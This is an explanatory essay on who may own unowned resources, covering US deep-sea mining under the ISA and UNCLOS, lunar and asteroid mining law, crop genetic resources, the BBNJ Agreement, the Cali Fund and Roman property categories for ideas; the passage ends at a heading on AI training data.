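The Clarion-Clipperton Zone covers about 4.4 million square kilometres. The Authority has 17 exploration contracts there, and its rules limit each nodule contract to 75,000 square kilometres, so together they cover at most 1.3 million. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), an article from the environmental news service Mongabay republished by The Maritime Executive, reports that American claims in the zone equal about half the area that the international community has designated for mining. If that means the contract areas, the American claims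 come to roughly 600,000 square kilometres. The comparison overstates the American position, because companies have only applied for most of that area. But most of the American applications arrived within 18 months, while the Authority took 25 years to issue its contracts.

The United States also awarded seabed exploration leases off American Samoa in November 2026. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 127,000 square kilometres, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). The common heritage of mankind does not apply to these leases because they lie within US jurisdiction, where UNCLOS too would give the minerals to the coastal state. They also come under a different statute and department.

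### Has the ban become custom?

The best evidence for a customary ban is the number of states that accept it. Antsygina points out in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that most states belong to the Authority and that many have passed laws requiring mining in the Area to involve it. China, Russia, Japan and Germany, which could all plausibly mine, have sought contracts from the Authority. Thirty-nine members and the African Group, which speaks for 49 countries, have reaffirmed that no other institution has jurisdiction over the Area.

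Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova object in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139* that these states are simply complying with a treaty they joined, so their conduct does not show that they would feel bound without it. There is also little evidence that states outside the treaty accept the rule.

Taken to its limit, this objection would make the most widely accepted treaties the hardest to turn into general law, because fewer outsiders would remain whose conduct could prove a custom. The United States itself has treated UNCLOS's navigation rules as custom since 1983. But most of those rules were older than the treaty, whereas Part XI set up a new institution and system of payments, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing those on an outsider.

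Even if the ban is customary law, it would not bind a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting. Eastwood and colleagues think the United States plainly qualifies, since it has always claimed a freedom to mine and has kept the 1980 Act operational. But the American record is mixed. President Nixon called the seabed's resources the common heritage of mankind in 1970, the Act uses the phrase, and the United States signed the 1994 Agreement. Lockheed Martin obtained Authority contracts through a British subsidiary while it held its American licences. Still, the United States has consistently rejected the claim that Part XI binds a state that has not joined, and this is the part of the common heritage principle that matters for TMC USA.

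Much also depends on the meaning of "appropriation", which UNCLOS does not define. Antsygina describes the disagreement. James Kraska and Digvijay Rewatkar argue that the Act appropriates nothing because it claims no sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights over the seabed. Rüdiger Wolfrum accepts that the common heritage of mankind is partly customary law but denies that the customary part forbids a state to mine on its own. Others, including André Nollkaemper, read the ban on appropriation as covering all exploration and mining outside the Authority's system.

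The narrow ban is very probably customary law, since even the United States disclaims sovereignty over the seabed. But a ban on owning the seabed does not by itself forbid taking its minerals, just as the ban on owning the high seas does not forbid fishing. The broad ban would stop TMC USA, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from states that the treaty already binds, so the American position on customary law is defensible on present evidence.

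The argument is weakest where it compares nodules to fish. A fishing fleet can leave enough fish to breed, but nodules take millions of years to form again, so a company that mines a site leaves nothing there for anyone else, even if it doesn't own the site. A court that looked at the effect of mining instead of the words of the Act might well call that appropriation.

The Authority's Secretary-General has proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on whether non-appropriation is customary international law, and on what UNCLOS members must do when someone mines outside the system. An opinion would not bind the United States. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that in July 2026 the members were far from agreeing to ask for one. They left it to Malta, whose ambassador had started the seabed debate in 1967, to compile their views.

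### Pollution duties

Mathlouthi asks which pollution duties bind a state that licenses the taking of nodules, leaving aside who may take them. UNCLOS covers the marine environment in Part XII, separately from the mining rules in Part XI. A state can therefore reject Part XI and still owe the environmental duties, if those duties are also customary international law. Mathlouthi argues that three of them are custom, namely the duties to prevent pollution, to supervise companies with due diligence, and to assess the environmental impact before work begins. The evidence includes American practice and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join.

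This argument needs less support from customary law than the argument about appropriation does. The United States already requires an impact statement under its own law, so it would find it hard to claim that it had always rejected the duty. The argument is also stronger because sediment from a mine can drift out of the licensed area into seabed that another state's company is exploring or that the Authority has closed to mining. No international body would supervise the work, so responsibility for the damage would fall on the United States.

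It is hard to say how clean the mining must be. Under Article 209 of UNCLOS, a state's rules for its own miners must be no less effective than the international ones. Mathlouthi accepts that this article does not bind the United States and uses it only as evidence of what due diligence requires. But the Authority has not finished its mining rules, so there is no full international standard yet against which to compare a state's rules. These environmental duties also would not require a company to pay royalties to the rest of mankind.

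### Would a buyer own the nodules?

If TMC USA gets its permit, lands a cargo of nodules in Texas and sells it to a refiner there, an American court would almost certainly treat the refiner as the owner, because the Act recognises the permit holder's right to own and sell what it recovers.

If the company shipped the cargo to Germany instead, the buyer's rights would be less secure. Germany is a party to UNCLOS, and Article 137(3) bars it from recognising rights in minerals that a company has taken from the Area without complying with Part XI.

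Eastwood and colleagues argue that this does not cancel the company's title everywhere. Courts usually decide who owns a movable thing under national law, including its rules on which country's law applies. A German judge might look to the law of the place where the cargo changed hands. If that was Texas, the judge would have to choose between the ordinary rule, under which the buyer owns the nodules, and Germany's promise not to recognise such a claim. No court has faced that choice, because nobody has yet sold nodules from a commercial mine.

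Someone would also have to challenge the buyer. The natural claimant is the Authority, on mankind's behalf, and it would need a court willing to hear the claim. Smelting the minerals might even remove the problem, because under the German Civil Code a person who makes a new thing from someone else's materials usually becomes its owner, and a bar of nickel is arguably a new thing.

So the title would probably be valid in the United States and doubtful elsewhere. That doubt could deter banks and insurers, and Antsygina asks how far the duty of non-recognition extends to such businesses. If UNCLOS members had to stop their insurers, refiners, commodity exchanges and ports from dealing with these nodules, mining under the American Act might not be profitable. Eastwood and colleagues answer that Article 137(3) concerns rights in the minerals and does not require a state to close its ports or restrict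 finance. It does not prevent a state from doing so either. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes port and market controls modelled on those against illegal fishing. States could apply these without first proving that the common heritage of mankind binds the United States.

### The companies' foreign partners

The American applicants depend heavily on other countries. Applicants for an exploration licence must show that they will have the necessary technology, and Lathrop notes that most of the partners they name are nationals of UNCLOS members. American Deep Sea Minerals, for example, identified four suitable ships, flagged in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. TMC USA has a Canadian parent and works with Allseas, a Swiss and Dutch offshore contractor.

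Lathrop argues that Article 139 obliges those countries to act. It requires each party to ensure that its nationals, and any company they or the state effectively control, follow Part XI when they carry out activities in the Area. On this reading, Canada must try to stop The Metals Company from mining through an American subsidiary. Eastwood and colleagues say the article covers only companies that a state has sponsored, because its wording closely follows Article 153, which sets out who may mine under the Authority.

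The wording supports Lathrop more than they acknowledge. Article 153 lists the same nationals and controlled companies but adds "when sponsored by such States", which Article 139 omits. What Canada would have to do is less clear. Antsygina points out that company law generally treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person, and that a parent's home state has little authority over a foreign subsidiary's conduct abroad. In any case, Canada would only have to take reasonable steps.

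### The NORI and TOML cases

Two of The Metals Company's other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), did accept the Authority's rules. Each holds an exploration contract, and the areas TMC USA has asked NOAA for overlap both contract areas. On 19 January 2026, NORI applied to the Authority to extend its contract. Three days later, TMC USA filed its combined application with NOAA.

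The Authority had already begun an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In March 2026 it asked NORI and TOML whether they had directly or indirectly helped to appropriate the Area outside UNCLOS, or had shared data from their contracts. The two contractors complained that the Authority had singled them out without a hearing or a clear legal basis. On 5 June they took it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and both asked for interim orders. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the unanimous ruling of 18 July in NORI's case.

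| What NORI asked for | What the Chamber ordered |
|---|---|
| Suspend the inquiry | The inquiry may continue, but the Authority must follow due process |
| Stop the Authority from issuing or relying on any findings | No such ban, but the Authority must explain its questions and give NORI reasonable time to answer |
| Keep the inquiry from harming the application for an extension | No such ban, but due process applies to the extension too |
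| Forbid the Authority to aggravate the dispute | Both sides must cooperate and avoid aggravating it |

The Authority had asked the Chamber to reject every request and make the companies pay its costs, but the Chamber did neither. Although Article 189 of UNCLOS bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, the Chamber held that fair procedure is a separate matter, which it can review. Antsygina observes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that this gives every contractor some protection. She disagrees with Louisa Casson of Greenpeace, who she says sees the litigation as merely a distraction from the company's American plans, though she agrees that it also serves those plans.

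A few days after the order, the Authority's Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July. The Authority can still suspend or end the contract for serious and persistent violations.

The Chamber has not decided whether the Authority treated the companies unlawfully or whether NORI and TOML are responsible for what TMC USA does, and it has not finally settled its own jurisdiction. Sister companies are separate persons in law, and neither NORI nor TOML has applied to NOAA. But if a corporate group can hold a site through one subsidiary under the Authority's rules while another takes the nodules under American law, the contract protects the group's position without restraining the group. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote that the final judgment could consider whether this is "a misuse of the doctrine of separate legal personality". TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, and the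 Authority had not yet considered extending it when NORI's was renewed.

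## Who may own the Moon, an asteroid or what is dug from them?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon but does not mention material dug from it. The dispute over American seabed mining centers on a similar distinction between owning a place and owning what is taken from it. Unlike the Law of the Sea Convention, the Outer Space Treaty has the United States as a party, along with Russia, China and more than a hundred other states. But space has no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority to decide who may mine.

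### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets all states explore and use outer space on an equal basis, with free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Under Article II, space "is not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means" (American Branch of the International Law Association, *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). A state could therefore run a base on the Moon for a century without gaining any title, whereas Denmark kept Eastern Greenland with very little use or occupation.

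The word "national" seems to leave room for private claims. In 2000 an American, Gregory Nemitz, used a website to register a claim to the asteroid Eros. When a NASA probe landed there the next year, he billed the agency $20 for parking. A federal court in Nevada dismissed his lawsuit in 2004 because he could not show that he owned anything.

Most lawyers close the loophole by citing Article VI, which makes states responsible for their nationals' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. A private title to lunar land would be worth little unless a state enforced it, and enforcing it would arguably amount to indirect appropriation by that state.

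Under Article VIII of the treaty, anything brought to the Moon or an asteroid still belongs to its owner, so a rival may not take a lander even though nobody owns the ground beneath it.

### Why "province" is weaker than "heritage"

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty also makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". The phrase describes an activity, whereas UNCLOS makes the seabed and its minerals themselves the common heritage of mankind. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but it creates no body to manage space activities and no formula for sharing the benefits, so each state largely judges for itself whether it has complied.

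Article 4 of the Moon Agreement, a separate treaty of 1979, makes exploration and use of the Moon the province of all mankind, and Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The drafters probably thought the two phrases differed in meaning, since otherwise they would hardly have needed Article 11.

On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that all of outer space is "the province of all humans" and open to a permanent American presence. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council's staff in Trump's first term, said the phrase does not make space a global commons in the legal sense (Smith, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, 2026). The British think tank Common Wealth, by contrast, describes space in *Star Wars* (2025) as one of humanity's few remaining commons and accuses rich countries and companies of trying to privatise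 it.

Pace is right if "commons" means something mankind owns collectively. But under Articles I and II, space is still a res communis, regardless of what governments call it.

### Is lunar ice like fish?

Lawyers who favour mining compare ice and metal from space to fish from the high seas. They argue that a miner owns what it extracts, although nobody owns the ground. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty allows "use", and Article II bans the appropriation of space and celestial bodies but does not mention material removed from them.

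States have also acted as owners of the material they brought back from the Moon. The United States treats the 382 kilograms of rock and soil from the Apollo missions as government property. The Soviet Union gave three tiny lunar fragments to the widow of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, and in 1993 a buyer paid $442,500 for them at Sotheby's in New York.

Opponents hold that removing a finite deposit appropriates the place. On this view, the comparison with fish is as weak for lunar ice as it is for seabed nodules, because the ice may have taken billions of years to collect. The treaty's ban on appropriation "by any other means" is broad, and free access to a crater is of little use once its only useful contents have gone. The scientific samples are weak evidence that commercial mining is allowed, since astronauts took only a few hundred kilograms of rock for research and nobody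 else lost anything.

Specialists disagree about how much agreement there is that extracting space resources is lawful. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, describes an emerging consensus that it is. It cites the Building Blocks, in which a working group based in The Hague proposes allowing extraction that respects Article II. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, calls the question highly controversial among states and experts.

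### A crater with no ice left

Suppose a crater near the Moon's south pole has one square kilometre of permanently shadowed floor. The top metre of soil weighs about 1.5 million tonnes, and 5 per cent of it, or 75,000 tonnes, is ice. A company extracts 2,500 tonnes of ice a year and sells it as drinking water and rocket fuel. After 30 years it has removed all the ice without ever claiming the crater.

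On the capture reading, the company owned each tonne of ice once it was in the company's tanks. It never owned the ice still in the ground, so a rival could have landed in the tenth year and dug at the far end of the crater. The crater is legally as open in the thirty-first year as it was in the first, though there is now little reason to go there.

On the depletion reading, the company has appropriated everything that made the crater valuable, but it is hard to say when. Extracting the first tonne of ice deprived others of almost nothing, and the last tonne was no different from the one before it. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as leaving half the ice, and someone with the authority to set it.

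How much latecomers lose also depends on scarcity. If hundreds of craters hold similar ice, they lose little when one is empty, but they lose far more if that crater is one of the few beside a ridge with enough sunlight to power a base. The NASA-led Artemis programme plans to use south polar water for fuel, radiation shielding and life support, according to *Space Mining*, so several users may want the same few sites.

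The capture reading fits Article II better in this case, because appropriating a place normally means acquiring it or excluding others from it, and the company did neither. But Article IX requires states to act with due regard for the interests of others, and Article I requires them to use space for the benefit of all countries. A state that let its company empty the best crater on the Moon might breach these duties even if it appropriated nothing.

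The comparison with fish is weakest for a small asteroid. The sea is still there after a trawler leaves, but a company could process a ten-metre asteroid until nothing remained. It would then have owned all the material while supposedly never owning the asteroid. One answer is that such a small rock is a movable thing, not a celestial body, though the treaty sets no minimum size for celestial bodies. In 2023 NASA hired TransAstra to build an inflatable bag that could enclose an object in space, which *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* compares to the right of capture in mining law.

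### National laws that give miners title

Several countries have written the capture reading into their own law.

| Law | What the miner gets | How the state avoids claiming territory |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | A citizen may own, use and sell the resources he obtains | Congress disclaims sovereignty over, and ownership of, any celestial body |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | The law declares that people can own space resources, and a company needs authorisation to mine them | The law covers resources, not land, and each mission must respect Luxembourg's international obligations |
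| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | A permit holder may extract and trade resources on terms set by the cabinet | The state licenses an activity and claims no ground |
| Japan, 2021 | A licensed company owns what it extracts under an approved plan, once it possesses the material and intends to own it | The law must not unreasonably harm other states' freedom to use space |

Japan lets licensed operators acquire space resources by occupatio, taking possession of what no one owns. President Trump's Executive Order 13914 of 2020 reaffirmed American support for commercial mining, consistent with the Act of 2015 (*The Space Review*). In June 2025, Italy also adopted a space law that covers the use of resources (Mak, 2025, *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*).

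Some governments say that these laws break Article II. The National Space Society, an American advocacy group, reported that these governments repeated the objection at the UN space committee in 2025, while others defended the laws as consistent with the treaty and necessary for innovation (NSS, 2025). One version of the objection is that a state cannot give away what it does not own.

That is true, but the laws can work without such a gift. Luxembourg can recognise a miner's title to a tank of water without having owned the crater, just as a French court can recognise a crew's title to its catch without France claiming the ocean. Luxembourg's courts must apply its law, but courts in a country that rejects the capture reading need not follow them. A licence would be harder to defend if it also ordered foreign companies to keep out of the crater.

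### The Moon Agreement

The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) goes much further than the Outer Space Treaty. It also covers every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Article 11 bars states, companies and individuals from owning any part of the Moon's surface or subsurface, or its natural resources "in place". The last two words suggest that somebody may own a resource after removing it.

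When mining "is about to become feasible", the parties must also set up an international regime to govern it. One purpose would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. The agreement thus provides for a space version of the International Seabed Authority but does not create one. It does not expressly ban mining in the meantime, and governments have disagreed about whether it amounts to a moratorium, as they did about the 1970 seabed declaration.

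Few states have joined the Moon Treaty. Marques de Azevedo's *Regulating Space Resource Activities in a Fair and Equitable Manner* (2024) reports fewer than 20 ratifications as of 2023, and Wikipedia's *Moon Treaty* lists 17 parties in May 2024. The United States, Russia and China are not among them. France and India signed the agreement but never ratified it.

Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) blames the lack of a mining regime for states' reluctance to join the Moon Agreement. States could not know what they would be agreeing to, and mining companies feared a tax on their profits for the benefit of poorer countries. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland, three professors of space law, argued in 2010 that most of the criticism was unjustified and aimed almost entirely at the words "common heritage of mankind". They have a point, because the agreement sets no royalty and creates no mining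 company. But Part XI of UNCLOS was the obvious model in 1979, and American companies already disliked what they had seen of it.

Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022, gave notice in January 2023 that it was withdrawing from the Moon Agreement, and left a year later. The order of events suggests that it saw a conflict between the two. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands evidently do not, since they have signed the Accords and remain parties to the Moon Agreement.

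### When does a safety zone become a fence?

The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration, in October 2020. The Accords are not binding, do not amend the Outer Space Treaty and create no enforcement body, as Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) explains. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open whether some extraction, perhaps emptying a whole crater, would count as appropriation.

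The Accords also provide for safety zones. A signatory announces where it is working and marks out the area where other activity could cause harmful interference. The zone should be no larger than the work requires and should end when the work does. Other signatories agree to respect reasonable zones, and everyone keeps the right of free access under the treaty.

Such zones have a practical purpose, since a careless landing could damage equipment a long way off. The Moon has no air to slow the dust and gravel that a landing rocket throws up.

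Critics object that a safety zone can exclude others as effectively as ownership would. The ice company might reasonably ask other spacecraft not to land within two kilometres of its plant. The crater is just over one kilometre across, so the zone would cover all of it. The work would last 30 years, until the ice ran out, and the company would have the deposit to itself for that time without claiming it or paying anyone for it.

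In 2016 Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski described how this could happen even without mining. The Moon has a few small peaks that are in sunlight nearly all the time. If someone put a single telescope on one of them, with a wire about 100 metres long, everyone else might have to keep away to avoid disturbing it.

Defenders reply that a zone is a temporary request to coordinate, like a navy's warning to ships during a firing exercise on the high seas. The comparison holds if the company must admit any rival that can work safely at the far end, because the zone then protects people and machines. But if the company may refuse entry until the last tonne is gone, the zone protects its claim to the ice, which Article II was meant to prevent. The Accords do not clearly settle whether the company may refuse. China and Russia have not signed the Accords and are not bound by them,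 but the treaty's duties of due regard and consultation bind both.

### The position at the end of 2026

Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Thirteen states have joined the International Lunar Research Station, a rival programme led by China and Russia, but only five countries have landed on the Moon (Jardine, *Lunar Takes #2*).

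The signatures are good evidence that the capture reading is gaining support, but they are not conclusive, because later practice settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties as a whole agree on it. The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) reported that Michelle Hanlon, who directs a space law centre at the University of Mississippi, thinks the treaty is too vague to resolve disputes over lunar territory.

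A working group of the UN space committee has been trying since March 2025 to agree on non-binding principles for mining. Steven Freeland, one of the three professors who had defended the Moon Agreement, drafted the first version, the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). He put the points on which states broadly agreed in one part, including free access and the ban on national appropriation. The other part contained provisions without a common understanding, and three of them bear directly on the crater:

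- Extraction is not inherently national appropriation.
- States may declare temporary safety zones around a mining site.
- States must avoid depleting the resources at a site or destroying a celestial body.

The provisions on extraction and depletion could form a compromise in which a company would own the ice it removed but would have to leave some behind. The draft also listed subjects states might take up later, including benefit-sharing and an international body to license mining. Those two would bring back much of what the Moon Agreement had promised.

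Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that states still had no common understanding on the extraction clause in October 2025. According to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026), Freeland, by then the working group's chair, published a consolidated draft in September 2026 that selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives. The group planned six meetings before April 2027. Freeland told delegates in April 2026 that the group hoped to reach consensus by the end of 2027, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

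Companies have signed contracts to sell lunar material, but none is known to have delivered any. In December 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four suppliers for $25,001 in total, mainly to establish that such sales are possible. The suppliers were to collect the soil and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. One of them, Lunar Outpost, asked for $1, but the lander carrying its rover fell over in March 2025. Another, Masten, went bankrupt. The Japanese company ispace and its European subsidiary held the other two contracts. The first ispace lander crashed in 2023, and the second, RESILIENCE, failed in 2025 (Space4Peace, *Moon mining is getting closer to reality*).

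Buyers have also ordered helium-3, a rare gas used to cool quantum computers. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres from the American company Interlune, for delivery by 2029. Roman law similarly allowed a fisherman to sell the next haul of his net before he had caught anything.

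## Do the categories fit genes, data and ideas?

Taking the last tonne of ice from a lunar crater leaves none for anyone else, but copying a plant's DNA sequence or the text of a novel leaves the original unchanged. Rose (2003), in *Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators*, points out that this removes one of the two main economic arguments for private property, because nobody needs to own a poem to save it from overuse. The other argument still applies, since people may put less work into writing poems or breeding wheat if everyone can copy the result at once.

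When a resource can't be used up, people worry instead that someone will claim exclusive rights to what was open, or profit from it without sharing. In 1994 an American, Larry Proctor, bought a bag of beans in Mexico. He picked out the yellow ones, bred from them and in 1999 obtained a US patent on a yellow bean he called Enola. Mexican farmers still had all their beans, but Proctor demanded royalties from companies that imported yellow beans into the United States. The patent office eventually rejected his claims, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2009.

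### One phrase, two opposite rules

In November 1983 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a non-binding undertaking on plant genetic resources, meaning seeds and other material from which breeders can develop new crops. FAO's *Resolution 8/83* (1983) states that these resources are "a heritage of mankind and consequently should be available without restriction".

Common heritage means that a seabed miner needs the Authority's permission, but the undertaking used the term to mean that a breeder should not need anyone's. The difference makes sense because a nodule that one company takes is gone, while a breeder who takes a handful of seed leaves the field standing and can grow more. In substance the undertaking treated crop genes as a res communis, since it called for open access and gave no institution the power to refuse it.

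Countries soon disagreed over what counted as heritage. The undertaking covered new commercial varieties and the lines breeders were still developing, as well as farmers' traditional varieties. Industrialised countries that gave breeders exclusive rights in new varieties objected. UPOV, the international union for the protection of those rights, listed the definition among the controversial provisions. Developing countries objected to making only the traditional varieties free, because a seed company could then collect them at no charge and sell the improved seed back under legal protection.

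FAO's members agreed in 1989 that breeders' rights were compatible with the undertaking, and in 1991 that states had sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 made sovereignty the general rule. A foreign collector now usually needs the consent of the country where a plant grows, on terms both sides accept. Sovereignty does not make the state the plant's owner, so an Ethiopian farmer can own the barley in his field while Ethiopia decides whether a foreign company may use the barley's genes.

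Developing states kept the common heritage of mankind out of the convention, according to Taylor in *The Common Heritage of Mankind*. They saw it as a threat to their right to benefit from resources in their own territory, and suspected that outsiders would interfere in the name of conservation or acquire intellectual property in what they found. Many of the same governments had fought for the principle at sea, but both positions served their interests. They could not reach the seabed nodules without help, so they wanted an institution to control access. The genes were already on their land, and open access mainly helped foreign companies.

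### A shared pool of seeds

Sovereign control works badly for crops, because a modern wheat variety may have ancestors from dozens of countries and a breeder could hardly negotiate with each country. In 1993 FAO's members decided to turn the undertaking into a binding treaty consistent with the 1992 convention (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2003). They adopted the treaty in 2001.

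The member states use their sovereign rights to put seeds of 64 crops and groups of forage plants into a common pool. Anyone who wants seed from the pool for research, breeding or training signs a standard contract. The recipient may not claim intellectual property that limits access to the material "in the form received", so Proctor could not have taken beans from the pool and patented them unchanged. Lawyers disagree about whether the wording also stops a company from patenting a gene it isolates from the seed.

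The standard payment depends on whether other breeders may freely use the new product in their own work. Suppose a company uses seed from the pool to breed a wheat variety and sells $10 million of it a year. If other breeders may freely use the variety, the company need not pay anything. If a patent stops them, the company owes 0.77 per cent of sales, or $77,000 a year. A seabed miner, by contrast, has to pay for taking the ore, whatever he does with it afterwards.

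This is a sensible rule for something that copying does not use up, because it charges only for the act that leaves others worse off. But the rule has raised little money. The first payment based on sales came in 2018, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when a Dutch vegetable seed company paid about $119,000. New varieties take years to breed, and companies can avoid the contract by using seed from their own collections.

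### Genes from the high seas

No state has sovereign rights over a microbe that lives in mid-ocean, and the common heritage rules in UNCLOS cover only minerals. A company could therefore patent a useful enzyme from such a microbe and owe other countries nothing. The 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ Agreement, is meant to change this.

The United States wanted to keep the common heritage principle out of the provisions on genetic resources. Goonesekere (2023), in *International Treaty Negotiations*, reports that the phrase disappeared from the draft in May 2019 and returned after developing states protested. Algeria, speaking for the African Group, compared a treaty without it to a ship "without a navigational instrument".

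The final text is a compromise. Article 7(b), which Goonesekere quotes, lists the common heritage of humankind, as set out in UNCLOS, among the parties' guiding principles. The next item is the freedom of marine scientific research, together with the other freedoms of the high seas. Since UNCLOS applies the common heritage principle to minerals, a government can accept Article 7(b) and still deny that microbes belong to humankind.

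The detailed rules also combine open access with sharing:

- **Collecting (Articles 11 and 12):** Any state or person may collect genetic resources, and no state may claim sovereign rights over them. Collectors must notify a public clearing house before and after the expedition, but they do not need its permission.
- **Sharing (Article 14):** The parties must share benefits fairly, including benefits from digital sequence information, the recorded order of the chemical units in DNA. Samples and data must go into collections and databases that others can use.
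- **Paying (Article 14):** Developed countries contribute to a fund each year, in proportion to what they pay towards the treaty's budget. The parties have still to decide how to share money from commercial products.

Goonesekere writes that companies will have to pay for these resources for the first time. That is likely but not yet settled, because the first regular payments come from governments. Her larger argument is that near-universal support for the agreement helps to make the common heritage of mankind customary law. She also relied on the fact that no state had pursued seabed mining on its own, which was true when she wrote in 2023, but the United States has since begun to process applications for such mining. The agreement also lists the common heritage principle alongside the freedom of the high seas, so its inclusion is rather weak evidence that states accept a duty to share.

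The agreement came into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*) and had 89 by May (LSE, *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement*). The parties will hold their first conference from 11 to 22 January 2027. The United Nations has already published two notices from expeditions that plan to collect samples.

### The fund that has raised $7,085

Sequence data also creates a gap in the 1992 convention. Suppose a botanist collects a leaf in Brazil with the government's consent, reads its DNA and posts the sequence in a public database. A cosmetics company in Japan can download the sequence without asking Brazil. Brazil could object to the posting, but closed databases would hurt researchers, including Brazilian ones.

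In 2024 the parties to the convention left the data open and set up the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that profit from it. They did not agree on whose data it is. The preamble to the decision, published by the CBD, notes that in some world views all natural genetic information belongs to Mother Earth, then recalls the sovereign rights of states over their natural resources. Third World Network reported that India pressed the point about sovereignty and that the negotiators added that the scheme was "without prejudice to national legislation".

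The fund asks larger companies in fields such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding for 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profits of $2 billion would pay $20 million based on profits or $10 million based on revenue. The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year.

By the end of 2025 one company had paid in $1,000. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that the money earned $7 in interest and the office charged a $10 fee, leaving $997. By 20 October 2026 the total had reached $7,085 from three small firms, two British and one Belgian, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

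The rates are only recommendations, and an adviser at an environmental charity told the newspaper that no country had passed a law to encourage payment. A company that pays is therefore at a disadvantage against competitors that do not. Some companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and once to a country that does not recognise the fund's certificate. The drug industry's federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how the federation's members use the data.

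The Cali Fund's basic difficulty is that it has nothing to withhold, since a company that ignores it can still download every sequence. The Seabed Authority can refuse a miner a contract, and without one the miner's title is doubtful in most of the world. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that the convention's parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and approved all their major texts. The president's draft in CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* kept the rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme. The draft would also let the fund start spending early if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had raised.

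### Roman categories for ideas

The Roman jurists did not apply their categories to ideas. Rose does this to ask why some creations should be open to everyone, and finds a counterpart among ideas for each kind of unowned or public thing.

| Roman class | Rose's counterpart | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all (res communes) | Ideas and works in the absence of intellectual property law | Their creator can hardly stop others from copying them |
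| Nobody's yet (res nullius) | Inventions and works that the law lets someone claim | Patent and copyright make it possible to acquire them |
| Belonging to a corporate body | Knowledge that scientists or artists share within a group | Members use it freely, but outsiders may not |
| Public | The internet, and works whose patent or copyright has expired | People gain more from them as more people use them |
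| Divine | The classics, and perhaps famous cartoon characters | They have a special standing, and each generation reworks them |

A single work can pass through several of these classes. An unprotected melody is a res communis, because anyone who hears it can hum it. Copyright law lets a composer own it. When the copyright expires, the melody enters the public domain, where everyone may use it. It does not become a res nullius, because nobody can acquire a new copyright in it.

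The first Mickey Mouse cartoon to reach cinemas, *Steamboat Willie*, entered the American public domain in 2024. A studio that makes a horror film from it owns what it adds, but cannot stop anyone else from using the 1928 film. In Hohfeld's terms, everyone has a liberty to copy the cartoon and a disability, meaning that they lack the legal power to acquire it.

Rose thinks that this status lasts forever. It usually does, but legislators can end it. In 1994 the US Congress gave copyright to many foreign works that had been free to use in the United States, including Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*. Orchestras now had to pay to perform them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Golan v. Holder* (2012).

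Rose also criticises the habit of treating folklore and traditional crops as res nullius because no single author created them. She argues that the plays of the Globe Theatre would then be ownerless too, since they also drew on ideas that were "in the air". She suggests treating such creations as the property of the community that made them. Her proposal answers the complaint about seed companies better than calling the seeds a heritage of mankind. It works best for a ritual or design that one community keeps. For wheat, it would bring back the problem of finding all the contributors, which the 2001 treaty solved with a pool.

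### Who owns the text that trains an AI model?

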